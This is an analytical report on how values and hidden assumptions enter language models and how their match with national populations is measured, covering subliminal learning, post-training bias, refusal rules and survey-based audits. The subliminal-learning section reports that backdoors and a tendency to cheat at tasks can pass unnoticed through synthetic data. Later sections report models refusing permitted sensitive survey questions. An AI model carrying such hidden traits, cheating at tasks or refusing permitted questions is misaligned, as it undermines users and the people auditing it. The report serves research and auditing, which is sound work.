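- **Training method.** Many teams fine-tune with a cheap technique called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time. A student whose weights could all change named it 3 percent of the time.
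- **Amount of data.** With 500,000 different lists, the trait passed strongly to both sorts of student. Repeating a small set of lists did much less than adding new ones.
- **Context.** In one test, a student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only about 13 percent without a system prompt.

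Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the wolf result in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA because it vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was too strong, since full training also passes on the trait if there is enough data. But it is still fair to call the effect fragile, since the ordinary procedure worked properly on only one of the four models that Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried in *Subliminal Steering*.

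The Apertus team searched its synthetic examples for names like "OpenAI", but a word search can't find a trait that doesn't show in the wording. Such traits pass mainly between related models, however, so the risk was lower for examples written by models unrelated to Apertus. A team that adapts Google's Gemma on a small budget, and also has Gemma write its example answers, would be at greater risk.

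A variant called phantom transfer is closer to how developers use synthetic data. The teacher model favors something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and answers everyday requests instead of continuing lists of numbers. Simple rules and a judge model then remove the answers they flag as hinting at the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still pick it up, even when they are built on a different model from the teacher. Follow-up work found that these answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and judge models could often spot. Phantom transfer is therefore probably less mysterious than the owl experiment, though the first round of filtering still missed the traces.

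Most of these experiments used simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or religion. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on more complicated things, including a hidden backdoor and a tendency to cheat at tasks, but they too found the effect sensitive to the exact set-up. They think more complex kinds of misalignment might spread in the same way. Reading the data and finding nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on it has no hidden assumptions, though these experiments don't show that a nation's view of family duty has ever passed through synthetic data unnoticed. An auditor would learn more by training a small model on the data, using the same method the developers plan to use, and testing it.

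### Raters, guidelines and refusals

Raters bring in assumptions more directly, because developers employ them to make judgements. Suppose the benefits office tells its raters to prefer "supportive" answers. One rater chooses a reply that praises the woman's devotion to her father, and another chooses one that tells her she may keep her job. Both have followed the guidelines. If most of the raters resemble the first, the reward model will learn to score devotion highly, even though that preference appears nowhere in the guidelines. A judge model makes the same sort of choice when its instructions are open to interpretation, as Alibaba's Qwen did for Apertus.

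This route is difficult to isolate in finished models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models from different regions rate political figures. The ratings differ by region, largely along the lines of the regions' main languages. But a developer's location also affects the training text, the languages the model has to support and the moderation rules it has to obey. YandexGPT, for instance, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts probably weigh more heavily in it than in a model that serves many languages. A Russian slant in its answers could come from the texts, the staff or the law, and the ratings alone can't show which.

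Rules on refusal are the most deliberate way that hidden assumptions get into a model. *Interim Measures* and the testing standard that followed it list the subjects that Chinese developers should treat as dangerous. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* treats the resulting silences as government censorship carried out by companies rather than a bias inherited from society. The rules are public, but their effect on a particular conversation is hidden, because a user who gets a vague or empty answer can't easily tell whether the model lacks the information or has learned to withhold it.

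Models made under no such law also tend to refuse certain questions. Zahraei and colleagues picked out 29 survey questions on subjects that Western safety training usually targets, such as the acceptance of gay people, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. Models that had been through full post-training refused 23.9 percent of these, compared with 12.4 percent of harmless questions on topics like the importance of family. ALLaM, a Saudi model specialised in Arabic, had the largest difference, at 37.6 percentage points. It is unclear from the figures whether its developers wanted this caution or whether it came from other people's methods and examples. Either way, a model developed in the region still had a habit that people usually attribute to Western companies.

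### Which stage matters most?

A country that adapts a foreign model can do a lot about the model's hidden assumptions at modest cost if they come mainly from post-training, but little if they come mainly from pre-training text. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) argue that post-training is the main source, at least for bias between countries. Most researchers have attributed the assumptions to pre-training text.

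The researchers compared seven base models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, with the post-trained versions that the same developers had released. They gave each model short stories about a clash between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down another's military aircraft after it crosses the border. They asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They swapped the order of the names, tried many pairs of countries, and kept the 31 of 79 stories for which the answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

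Their score is the natural logarithm of the odds that a model sides with China. Zero means even odds, +1 means about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 about 20 to 1. These are the scores of the four Chinese models in English:

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
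| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from nearly even odds to about 18 to 1. Its preference even extended to invented countries, favouring the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and disfavouring the English-sounding Bretherland. All three Western models moved against China after post-training. Six of the seven families, all but Yi, shifted in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country.

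The evidence for Qwen is strong, but the evidence for the general claim is weaker. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as six to one about one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032), but seven families are still a small sample, and Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. When the researchers let Qwen explain its reasoning before answering, its actual choices were almost even, although the underlying odds still favoured China by a little over 2 to 1.

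The base models were not quite neutral either. Leaving out GLM, whose supposed base model behaved as if it might already have had some post-training, they all leaned slightly against China, with scores from −0.73 (odds of 2 to 1) to −0.15. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model might have a preference that these questions fail to bring out, since it has never learned to answer questions. Post-training might then reveal a bias the model had already learned from the text. They could not tell which step of post-training was responsible, or whether anyone had intended the result. The models were small, and the stories left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and other subjects on which Chinese developers have the firmest rules.

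*It's the Humans, Not the Data* is therefore too sweeping a title. The comparison does show that a developer's later choices can create or expose a strong national preference in a model whose base version barely displays one. That is a reason for a country adapting a foreign model to start from the base version instead of the finished chatbot.

Translation also provides evidence that the training text matters. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measures the probability that models assign to the texts of different political parties, and how well they translate them. Parties whose texts are assigned lower probabilities tend to get worse translations. This holds even when the probabilities come from the base model and the translations from its post-trained version, which suggests that post-training did little to change the unequal treatment. The result is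 a correlation, and a poor translation of a party's programme is not the same as an opinion about the party. But an official who used such a model to translate letters from the public might serve some citizens worse than others, and the polite manner the model learned in post-training would not reveal this.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A developer can teach a model a judgement about who was in the right by using examples and scores. A model's ease with one party's vocabulary builds up over a huge amount of text, and developers who never thought to test it had no reason to correct it. In the experiment with Chinese state media, which falls somewhere between these two cases, a political outlook learned from text survived post-training, perhaps because the post-training was in English and unrelated to China.

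Even when a model declines to answer a survey question, it has assigned a probability to each point on the answer scale, and researchers with access to the model's internal numbers can read these probabilities. Zahraei and colleagues compared them with the average answer of people in the country, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible distance. If people average 3 on a five-point scale and the model's answer is 4, the two are 1 point apart out of a possible 4, so the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

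On the 29 sensitive questions, the answers that the models gave freely scored 0.690, and the distributions behind their refusals scored 0.718. The distributions behind the refusals were closer to the surveys in both the average and the spread of opinion. This was true of 19 of the 23 models that had some form of alignment training. In these cases, the models may have picked up roughly what people think from the pre-training text, and later training may have suppressed those answers.

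The difference is small, about a ninth of a point on a five-point scale. It compares refused questions with answered ones, so part of it may come from which questions the models refuse. On a broader set of 222 questions that judge models had rated as sensitive, the difference in average scores disappeared. The distributions come from models that had already been through post-training, so they don't directly show what the models learned from the text alone. A closer match also isn't always an improvement, because some of the questions concern domestic violence, where a state that guarantees minimum rights might prefer a refusal to the majority's opinion.

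On 11 of the 29 questions, the models often refused to answer despite having fairly accurate knowledge. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, they answered readily, but their answers differed from the survey results. Zahraei and colleagues attribute this difference to what the models had learned about the region and expect that only training data from there would help. That is plausible, but the answers alone don't show whether the pre-training text or the later training examples caused the difference.

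Testing a model at every stage of training could separate the two. The developers of OLMo publish its intermediate versions, and Zahraei and colleagues tested three versions of the larger model. Its refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6 percent after training on preferred answers and 35.7 percent after a last round of reinforcement learning. The score of the answers it did give rose from 0.599 to 0.670 and then stayed at about that level. So an auditor can quite easily find the stage of training that led to a refusal. The woman's question about her father and her brother is closer to the questions on gender equality. A model will probably answer it without hesitation, and nothing in the reply will prompt anyone to ask where the answer came from.

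## How is the match between a model and a population measured?

An auditor who can't trace a model's assumptions to their source can still compare its answers with people's. Most value audits start from an existing survey, since someone has already paid to question thousands of people. The most common choice is the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each.

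The auditor first picks questions that a model can sensibly answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested four small models on the 143 questions left after dropping all those about income, health and personal experience. It also changed phrases like "your life" to "human life" so that the models would refuse less often.

Researchers also choose how the model replies. It can give only a number, or it can reason first and then give the number. The software can pick the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), or it can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots normally do. With random draws, the same question may get a different answer each time.

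People's answers form a distribution, the percentage choosing each option, and many comparisons need one from the model too. An auditor with access to the model's internal numbers can read off the probability of each option, as Zahraei and colleagues did. Without access, the auditor can ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state the percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used stated percentages for GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and several others. Asking for percentages works with any chatbot, but it comes close to asking the model to guess what people think. A model can accurately estimate how a country is split over family duty and still side with the brother when the woman writes in.

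### KorNAT, a test for one country

*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most thorough national test so far. It covers South Korea, with about 4,000 questions on social values and 6,000 on common knowledge. The knowledge questions come from school textbooks and reference books and have right answers. Their pass mark is 60 percent, the same as in Korea's school-equivalency exam. The Apertus team's questions about Switzerland also test knowledge rather than values.

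To write the value questions, the team first collected 1,644 keywords for issues Koreans were arguing about, drawn from reports on social conflict and a year of news. It then gave GPT-3.5 a keyword, a news article and some guidelines, and had it draft survey questions. The researchers thought this would reduce human bias. It also meant that an American model framed Korea's disputes first, but thirty-four Korean-speaking graduates then edited the drafts, and seven of them checked the results again.

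The team put the questions to 6,174 Korean adults online and collected about 219 answers to each. It discarded people who failed trick questions or contradicted themselves when the same question came up in different words. People aged 60 and over make up 20 percent of the population but only 11 percent of the respondents, so the team gave their answers more weight. It also adjusted for gender, education, region and income. Weighting can't correct for any differences between older people who take online surveys and those who don't.

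One question asks whether the law should require insurance for electric scooters and similar vehicles. These are the results:

| Answer | Share of Koreans |
|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 2.8% |
| Disagree | 12.2% |
| Neutral | 6.8% |
| Agree | 54.1% |
| Strongly agree | 24.1% |

A model's score on a question is the share of people who chose the same option. On one question, a model that answers "agree" gets 0.541, and one that answers "strongly agree" gets 0.241. The final score is the average over all the questions. Because Koreans disagree with one another, even a model that always picked the most popular option would average only 0.450.

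The rule uses the whole distribution, but a model scores highest by always giving the most common answer. If a model gave each answer to the scooter question as often as Koreans do, its expected score would be 0.028² + 0.122² + 0.068² + 0.541² + 0.241², or about 0.37, compared with 0.541 for always answering "agree". The rule also ignores the order of the options, so "disagree" scores higher than "neutral" here, even though "neutral" is closer to what most people answered.

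Lee and colleagues offer two variants. One merges "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", which raises the best possible score to 0.626. The other makes "neutral" the only right answer when neither side has more than half the public. In the invented country, 55 percent agree that children must care for their parents themselves, and 40 percent disagree. If 6 percent of the public switched from agreeing to disagreeing, a model would get full marks under this variant for answering "neutral", which only 5 percent of the public chose.

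A middle option is hard to interpret. According to *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), people choose it both when they hold a moderate opinion and when they haven't made up their minds, and earlier survey research found that it makes questions on polarising subjects less valid. The choice of variant also changes which model ranks first. Google's PaLM-2 came first under the original rule and the merged one, while HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, came first under the neutral one.

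GPT-4 declined to answer an average of 557 of the value questions, and the scoring left those out, so a model could in principle improve its score by avoiding the questions it would get wrong. Asking GPT-3.5 how someone from Korea would respond raised its score under the original rule from 0.290 to 0.334. Asking it how someone from the United States would respond also raised its match with Koreans, to 0.324. Most of the improvement evidently came from asking about other people at all, rather than from mentioning Korea.

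### NaVAB and the values of newspapers

*Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents NaVAB, a test for the values of China, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. KorNAT was based on a survey of Koreans, but NaVAB's values come from the media, and no citizens were surveyed in any of the five countries.

The Chinese texts come from the foreign ministry's website, the newspaper *People's Daily*, an official study app and Hong Kong government press releases. The British texts come from the BBC, and the American ones from CNN and *The New York Times*. The German texts come from a collection that Majstorovic, in *Public Domain Newspapers (German)*, describes as 13 billion words of scanned text from historical newspapers, so any values they contain are largely those of earlier generations of Germans.

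Software sorts the articles into topics, and GPT-4 extracts statements of value from the ones on sensitive subjects. The extracted statements aren't always values. In the sample that GPT-4 is told to imitate, a sentence about Barack Obama living in Indonesia as a child becomes a statement that he suffered racial discrimination there but remained unmoved. That statement describes one man's childhood rather than a value, and the original sentence doesn't mention discrimination.

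Statements from the same nation sometimes conflicted, which the researchers regarded as "inconsistent with the expectation of value coherence". In the next step, they therefore used software over five rounds to find each source's dominant stance and delete statements that strayed too far from it. This removes a country's disagreements from the test before it is used on any model.

To check the result, volunteers compared 100 of the remaining statements from each nation with one chosen statement and found no conflicts. But about 99 percent of the statements were unrelated to it, so they could hardly have conflicted with it.

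NaVAB's results also depend heavily on the format. In the multiple-choice format, the model chooses between a statement and its opposite. In the other, it answers a question freely, and a GPT model judges which of the two statements the answer is closer to. GPT-4 scored 0.925 on quoted Chinese statements in the first format and 0.509 in the second. Choosing at random would score about 0.5. Shi and colleagues consider both formats reliable because the pattern across models and nations is fairly consistent. A more natural reading is that a model can recognise a newspaper's position when shown it, without clearly favouring that position when it answers freely.

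The NaVAB paper acknowledges that media sources may not capture a nation's core values or the diversity of its people. It nevertheless treats the similar scores on official statements and on statements the media quoted from individuals as a sign that individuals and official media largely agree. This is weak evidence, because the same outlets chose whom to quote. NaVAB is better described as a test of agreement with selected publications, and most of the Chinese ones belong to the state or the ruling party.

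Questions can also be chosen less drastically. For a Sri Lankan test, *LKValues* (2026) selected questions by hand from established international questionnaires. It kept those whose answers would reveal an underlying value, such as respect or family orientation, and then dropped any whose value didn't make sense in Sri Lanka.

### Two measures, and what each one misses

Once the auditor has both sets of answers, there are many ways to calculate how well they match. Two common methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

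The simpler measure compares averages. Zahraei and colleagues divided the distance between the model's mean answer and the public's by the range of the scale (the highest option minus the lowest), then subtracted the result from 1.

The other is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares whole distributions. If P is the public's distribution, Q is the model's and M is the halfway mixture (P + Q)/2, then

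JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over the answer options. The formula has a simple interpretation. Someone tosses a coin to choose between the public and the model, draws one answer from whichever it picked, and shows it to you. The divergence is how much that answer tells you, on average, about where it came from. If the distributions are identical, it tells you nothing, and the divergence is 0. If the answer always gives away its source, the divergence is 1 bit, the maximum.

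*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) lists a World Values Survey question on national pride, with answers from 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all proud). Suppose half the people in the invented country answer 1 and half answer 4, while a model told to answer as a citizen always answers 2 (quite proud).

The public's mean is 2.5 and the model's is 2. The range is 4 − 1 = 3, so the first measure gives 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83, which suggests a good match even though no citizen gave the model's answer. The divergence is at its maximum of 1 bit, because the model answers only 2 and people answer only 1 or 4, so a single answer is enough to tell which of them it came from.

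A drawback of the divergence is that it treats the options as unordered labels. If everybody in a country answers "very proud", a model that answers "quite proud" gets the same divergence of 1 bit as one that answers "not at all proud".

Liu and colleagues use a third measure, the Wasserstein distance (also called the earth mover's distance), which avoids both problems. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both the share of answers that move and how many steps they move. In the example, half the answers move one step, from 1 to 2, and half move two steps, from 4 to 2, so the distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Dividing this by the range, 3, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.50.

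| Public's answers | Model's answers | Comparison of means | Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 is best) | Wasserstein score | KorNAT's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 4 | Always 2 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All 1 | Always 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All 1 | Always 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 1, half 4 | 1 and 4 equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Small differences in the formula also affect the score. In their European study, Wightman and colleagues divided by the number of options instead of the range, so the worst possible score on a four-point question is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, not 0. A score of 0.7 may therefore mean different things in different studies.

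A score also has to be compared with a baseline. GPT-5 averaged 0.862 across all countries in Liu and colleagues' study, but that number is hard to interpret on its own, because even DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.786 for Egypt, its worst country. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated how well the average opinion of all the surveyed countries matched opinion in each country. DeepSeek-R1's raw scores for the United States and Chile were almost equal, at 0.897 and 0.895, but compared with this baseline, it did about as well as expected for the United States and worse than expected for Chile.

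### How steady are the results?

Libovický's experiment shows that an auditor's technical choices can decide the outcome of an audit. He scaled every answer to between 0 and 1 and averaged the squared differences between the model's answers and a population's mean answers. By this measure, the American and British publics are 0.009 apart, and the German and Iranian publics, the most distant pair he compared, are 0.069 apart.

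The small Mistral model, from France, was 0.022 from the American public when it reasoned before answering and the software drew its words at random. That is about the distance between two Western countries. With greedy decoding instead, the same model was 0.188 from the American public on the same questions, nearly three times the distance between Germans and Iranians.

He also found a problem that none of the measures above can detect, because they take one question at a time. People's answers to different questions are often related. For example, someone who wants a stronger role for religion in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated how strongly the answers to every pair of questions were related, first across people and then across repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two patterns. Distances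 between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral, in the set-up that gave it the best average match, was 1.62 from the Americans, and its answers were much more strongly related to each other than people's are. Across all the set-ups, a closer match on the averages tended to come with a worse match on the pattern.

These were small models, and some of their faults may not carry over to larger ones. Each run also put all the questions to the model in one conversation, so its earlier answers could have influenced the later ones, which may explain some of the rigidity.

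Wording also matters, though how much depends on what counts as a change. *The Generation Gap* (2024) tested models on 249 questions from the World Values Survey, using eight different prompts. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3 percent of the questions. But for 95.5 percent of them, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours, so small shifts were more common than reversals. The answer format seems to matter more. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) used a popular online politics quiz and found that models forced to choose an option gave very different results from models free to answer as they liked.

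Newer models still have this problem. When Wightman and colleagues repeated each question in identical words, Claude Opus 4.6 departed from its most common answer only 5 percent of the time, but DeepSeek V4 did so 25 percent of the time and gave the same answer every time on just 15 percent of the questions. Their overall results were similar when they took this variation into account.

The score also depends on the language of the questions. Liu and colleagues found that asking in the language of a country's own questionnaire improved models' match with that country in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons. Averaged over the models, the match with China rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. The gain is modest, but a government that tests in its own language and compares the result with a foreign study done in English could wrongly credit the gain to its developers.

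Finally, a good score on the World Values Survey may reflect memorization. The survey has been around since 1981, so models have probably read its questions, its published results and even papers about testing models with it. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly for this reason. They also point to research suggesting that the World Values Survey's broad value scales don't measure quite the same thing in every culture and are safest to compare among rich democracies. This is less of a problem for tests within one country, but it affects comparisons between countries, such as a claim that a model fits Egyptians worse than Swedes.

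### Do survey answers predict what people want in a real case?

Even a perfectly steady test would not show how much people's general opinions tell us about particular cases. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (October 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset that bears on this question. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, at least 150 in each country, who filled in two standard questionnaires about values. The participants then chose realistic situations that they considered important and distinctive in their culture, covering matters such as family, work and religion. For each situation, they ranked the values that should guide the answer and wrote the answer they thought right.

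The researchers checked whether a person's questionnaire answers predicted their rankings, such as whether someone who rated tradition above independence in general also put tradition first when dealing with an actual family quarrel. The questionnaire put pairs of values in the right order about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The real connection may be somewhat stronger, for several reasons. The questionnaire has only about two questions for each of its ten values, so any one person's profile is noisy. A language model translated the values that people ranked into those ten, and it must have made some mistakes. The participants had also picked situations in which values conflict. Finally, the 53 percent result describes individuals, whereas a government cares about the public as a whole, where much of the noise would cancel out.

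But noise is unlikely to explain everything, because the priorities changed systematically with the subject. On questions of law, rights and social justice, participants gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction. On personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity. A developer who knew only how Koreans feel about conformity in general wouldn't know which way to adjust the benefits adviser for the woman's question, which involves family, the law and her own career.

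Another method is to show people two replies and ask which they prefer, as developers do when they train reward models. To see what such choices reveal, Yao and colleagues examined a separate set of conversations from the PRISM collection, which the Apertus team also used. They selected conversations about values or controversial subjects in which users had explained their preferences, and used a language model to sort the explanations. Only 11.4 percent cited values, while 55.7 percent cited helpfulness and 29.5 percent cited factual accuracy. People did not mention values steadily more often as the two replies diverged in the values they expressed.

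People don't always state their real reasons, so 11.4 percent may be too low. Still, the result casts some doubt on KorNAT's own check. KorNAT showed Koreans answers with reasons from PaLM-2 and Llama-2, the best and worst models under the merged rule, and asked which was closer to their own opinion. Most people chose PaLM-2 on 94 of 100 questions, but some of them may have chosen it because its argument was better written.

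Re3Culture also adds to the evidence that a national average is a crude target. On the first of the two questionnaires, the average distance between demographic groups within a country was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between countries. The researchers sought a broad mix of ages, regions and ethnic groups but don't claim that their samples match the national populations. Groups drawn from 150 people are small, so some of the distance between them must be due to chance. But chance can't easily explain all of it, because random subsets of a country's participants resembled the full sample more closely than single demographic groups did.

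Each participant also answered twice, once for themselves and once according to what they believed their community expects. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. When models imitated members of these communities, they usually came closer to the supposed expectations than to people's own wishes. So a model could match everyone's idea of a typical Korean while fitting actual Koreans less well, and a survey that doesn't specify which kind of answer to give would not reveal the difference.

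### Better designs

Some of these criticisms are easy to address. An auditor can ask each question in several wordings, draw dozens of answers to each wording instead of one, and report more than one measure. KorNAT used five prompts for every question and reported the spread. Libovický recommends the last two steps, and also letting the model reason before it answers. Auditors should publish results for each major group alongside the national figure, report how often the model refused, and include baselines. One useful baseline is how closely two random halves of the human sample match, since no model can reasonably be expected to match the public better than the halves match each other.

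*Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents DOVE, a method that compares the values expressed in writing instead of answers to multiple-choice survey questions. It starts from about 15,000 essays, articles and blog posts by people in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States on subjects such as the role of money in life. Language models extract the values each text expresses and compile them into a list, splitting entries that are too broad and merging rare ones. The models under test then write about the same subjects, and DOVE compares the distribution of values in their writing with the distribution in the human texts. It uses a measure related to the earth mover's distance, in which moving between similar values adds less to the distance than moving between unrelated ones.

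DOVE addresses three of the problems: the artificial format, the loss of disagreement in averages, and the model's ability to recognise the expected answer. About 500 texts per culture are enough for a stable result. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.32 with models' performance on other cultural tasks, which is higher than for the older tests it was compared with but accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation. It also lacks the main strength of a survey, a random sample of the country, because it relies on people who publish essays and blog posts.

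Neither DOVE nor a survey shows whether a model reaches its answers for the same reasons people do. In one Re3Culture example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first was concerned about accuracy and the second about social harm and public order. They might disagree about a true report that caused a panic. Frazier and Reddie's plan to compare reasons as well as outcomes addresses this problem most directly. Re3Culture's ranked values partly address it and are easier to score than free explanations.

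A judge model found the participants' written answers consistent with their ranked values 95.3 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the top two values, this fell to 84.5 percent. The order of the values therefore carries some information, but most answers were still consistent with the wrong order, so an auditor would need many cases to tell apart two models that share the same values but rank them differently.

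For the benefits adviser, the best test would probably combine these approaches. The office could take a few hundred real letters, anonymised, and have a random sample of the public, including people who rely on benefits, rank the considerations that a reply should respect. It would give each letter to the model many times, in several wordings, and compare the spread of the model's priorities with the spread among the public. It would mark the legal content separately, as right or wrong. This would test the model on the kind of replies the office actually sends, but it would cost far more than running 143 survey questions overnight, and it would still cover only the kinds of letters that somebody thought to include.

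## Do home-built models match their own people better than foreign ones?

A model's knowledge of a country is easier to test than its alignment with the values of the people there. Chae and colleagues ran what they believe is the first comparison of sovereign models across several countries and languages, and they mostly tested knowledge. Eight of the ten models they compared came from companies or institutes in China, France, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small version of Meta's Llama 3, represented the American products that sovereign models compete with.

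### What the models know

The researchers collected 787 multiple-choice questions in six languages, mainly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question names four festivals and asks which was not among the four major holidays of the Joseon dynasty. About 70 percent of the questions cover history, society and traditions. The rest cover geography, language, popular culture and, in Chinese and Thai, some mathematics and science. Each model answered the whole set five times. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o and for the best home-built model in each language.

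| Language | Best home-built model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2 (Alibaba) | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| French | Mistral-123B (Mistral) | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Korean | HyperCLOVA X (Naver) | 71.7 | 87.6 |
| Thai | Typhoon (SCBX) | 45.8 | 72.7 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 (AI Sweden) | 61.4 | 95.0 |

Only the Chinese model, Qwen2, beat GPT-4o, and part of its lead may come from having learned to do this kind of test well. The Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public benchmark on which Alibaba had already reported Qwen2's results. The small and large versions of Qwen2 got identical scores on these questions, although the large one did better in every other language.

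The Thai and Norwegian comparisons are uneven because Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 have about 8 billion weights, while Chae and colleagues class GPT-4o among models with more than 70 billion. Nordic-Llama3 also isn't a Norwegian model, since a Swedish institute made it for several Nordic languages. The small Llama 3 is a fairer comparison because the developers of both models started from it. It scored 47.1 percent in Thai, slightly more than Typhoon, and 62.4 percent in Norwegian, one question more than Nordic-Llama3. So the extra training on Thai and Nordic text added no measurable knowledge of either country. The training did improve Typhoon's Thai. Two Thai speakers who read the models' answers to open questions gave Typhoon 3 out of 5 for fluency and Llama 3 only 1, but thought Llama 3's answers fitted Thai culture slightly better.

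Building at home seemed to help when models had similar general ability. HyperCLOVA X scored lower than Mistral's large model in the five other languages but beat it by 14 points in Korean. Exaone 3.5, a later Korean model from LG, also lost to Meta's Llama 3.3 in the other five languages but narrowly beat it in Korean, by 75.2 percent to 73.0, even though Llama has more than twice as many weights. A Korean developer can apparently get more knowledge of Korea into a model of a given ability than a foreign developer would, but a foreign model that is much stronger overall will still score higher.

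Chae and colleagues did not detect this advantage in their own statistical test. Models averaged 77.3 percent on questions about their home country and 65.0 percent on the others, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. However, the test mixes easy exams with hard ones and strong models with weak ones. For instance, the home average includes the American models' near-perfect scores on the easy English questions.

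The researchers also recruited 15 native speakers, two or three for each country, to rate the models' writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. In one Thai prompt, a business traveller has heard that Thais regard some body parts as sacred and others as unclean, and asks how to avoid touching anyone inappropriately. For cultural fit on questions like this, Korean raters scored GPT-4o at 4.8 and HyperCLOVA X at 4.3. Thai raters scored GPT-4o at 4.0 and Typhoon at 3.0, and Norwegian raters scored GPT-4o at 5.0 and the Nordic model at 1.8. An earlier version of Exaone, which LG designed for Korean users, wrongly suggested that guests should wear traditional dress to a Korean wedding.

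A home-built model won outright only once, at continuing a passage from a Korean novel. HyperCLOVA X scored 4.7 for cultural fit and GPT-4o scored 4.3, but there were three Korean raters, so one extra point from one of them would account for the difference.

All ten models came out in 2024 and are now several generations old, so their scores are of little use to a government choosing a model today. Several of the home-built models were easier to trick into harmful answers than Llama 3.

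The results provide even less evidence about values. An immigrant can pass Norway's citizenship test and still disagree with most Norwegians about family, religion and the state.

### Do models resemble their makers?

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* measures models' opinions indirectly. The researchers first gave a model a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", without hinting that they wanted its opinion. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model the description it had written and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive". They did this for 19 models and 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supports.

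Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English differed most over Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, whom the American models treated more favourably, and over Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders, whom the Chinese models treated more favourably. Two home-built Arabic models, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, favoured conservative and nationalist figures more than almost any other model. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, stood out as progressive when it answered in French or Spanish.

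But models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini preferred figures associated with equality and environmentalism, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, preferred those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was friendlier to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's to China and Russia. These differences seem to follow the companies and their markets. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but could matter because so many people use these systems.

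One weakness of the method is that each model graded its own description. If a Chinese model and an American one wrote equally neutral accounts of a Hong Kong activist but had different ideas of what neutral writing looks like, their ratings would still differ. Bladon and Bent's stories about clashes between countries don't have this problem, and most models moved towards their developer's country during post-training in that test too.

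Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, also conclude that models reflect the countries that produced them. They took 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They had two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) set out the arguments on each side and then agree or disagree with each statement.

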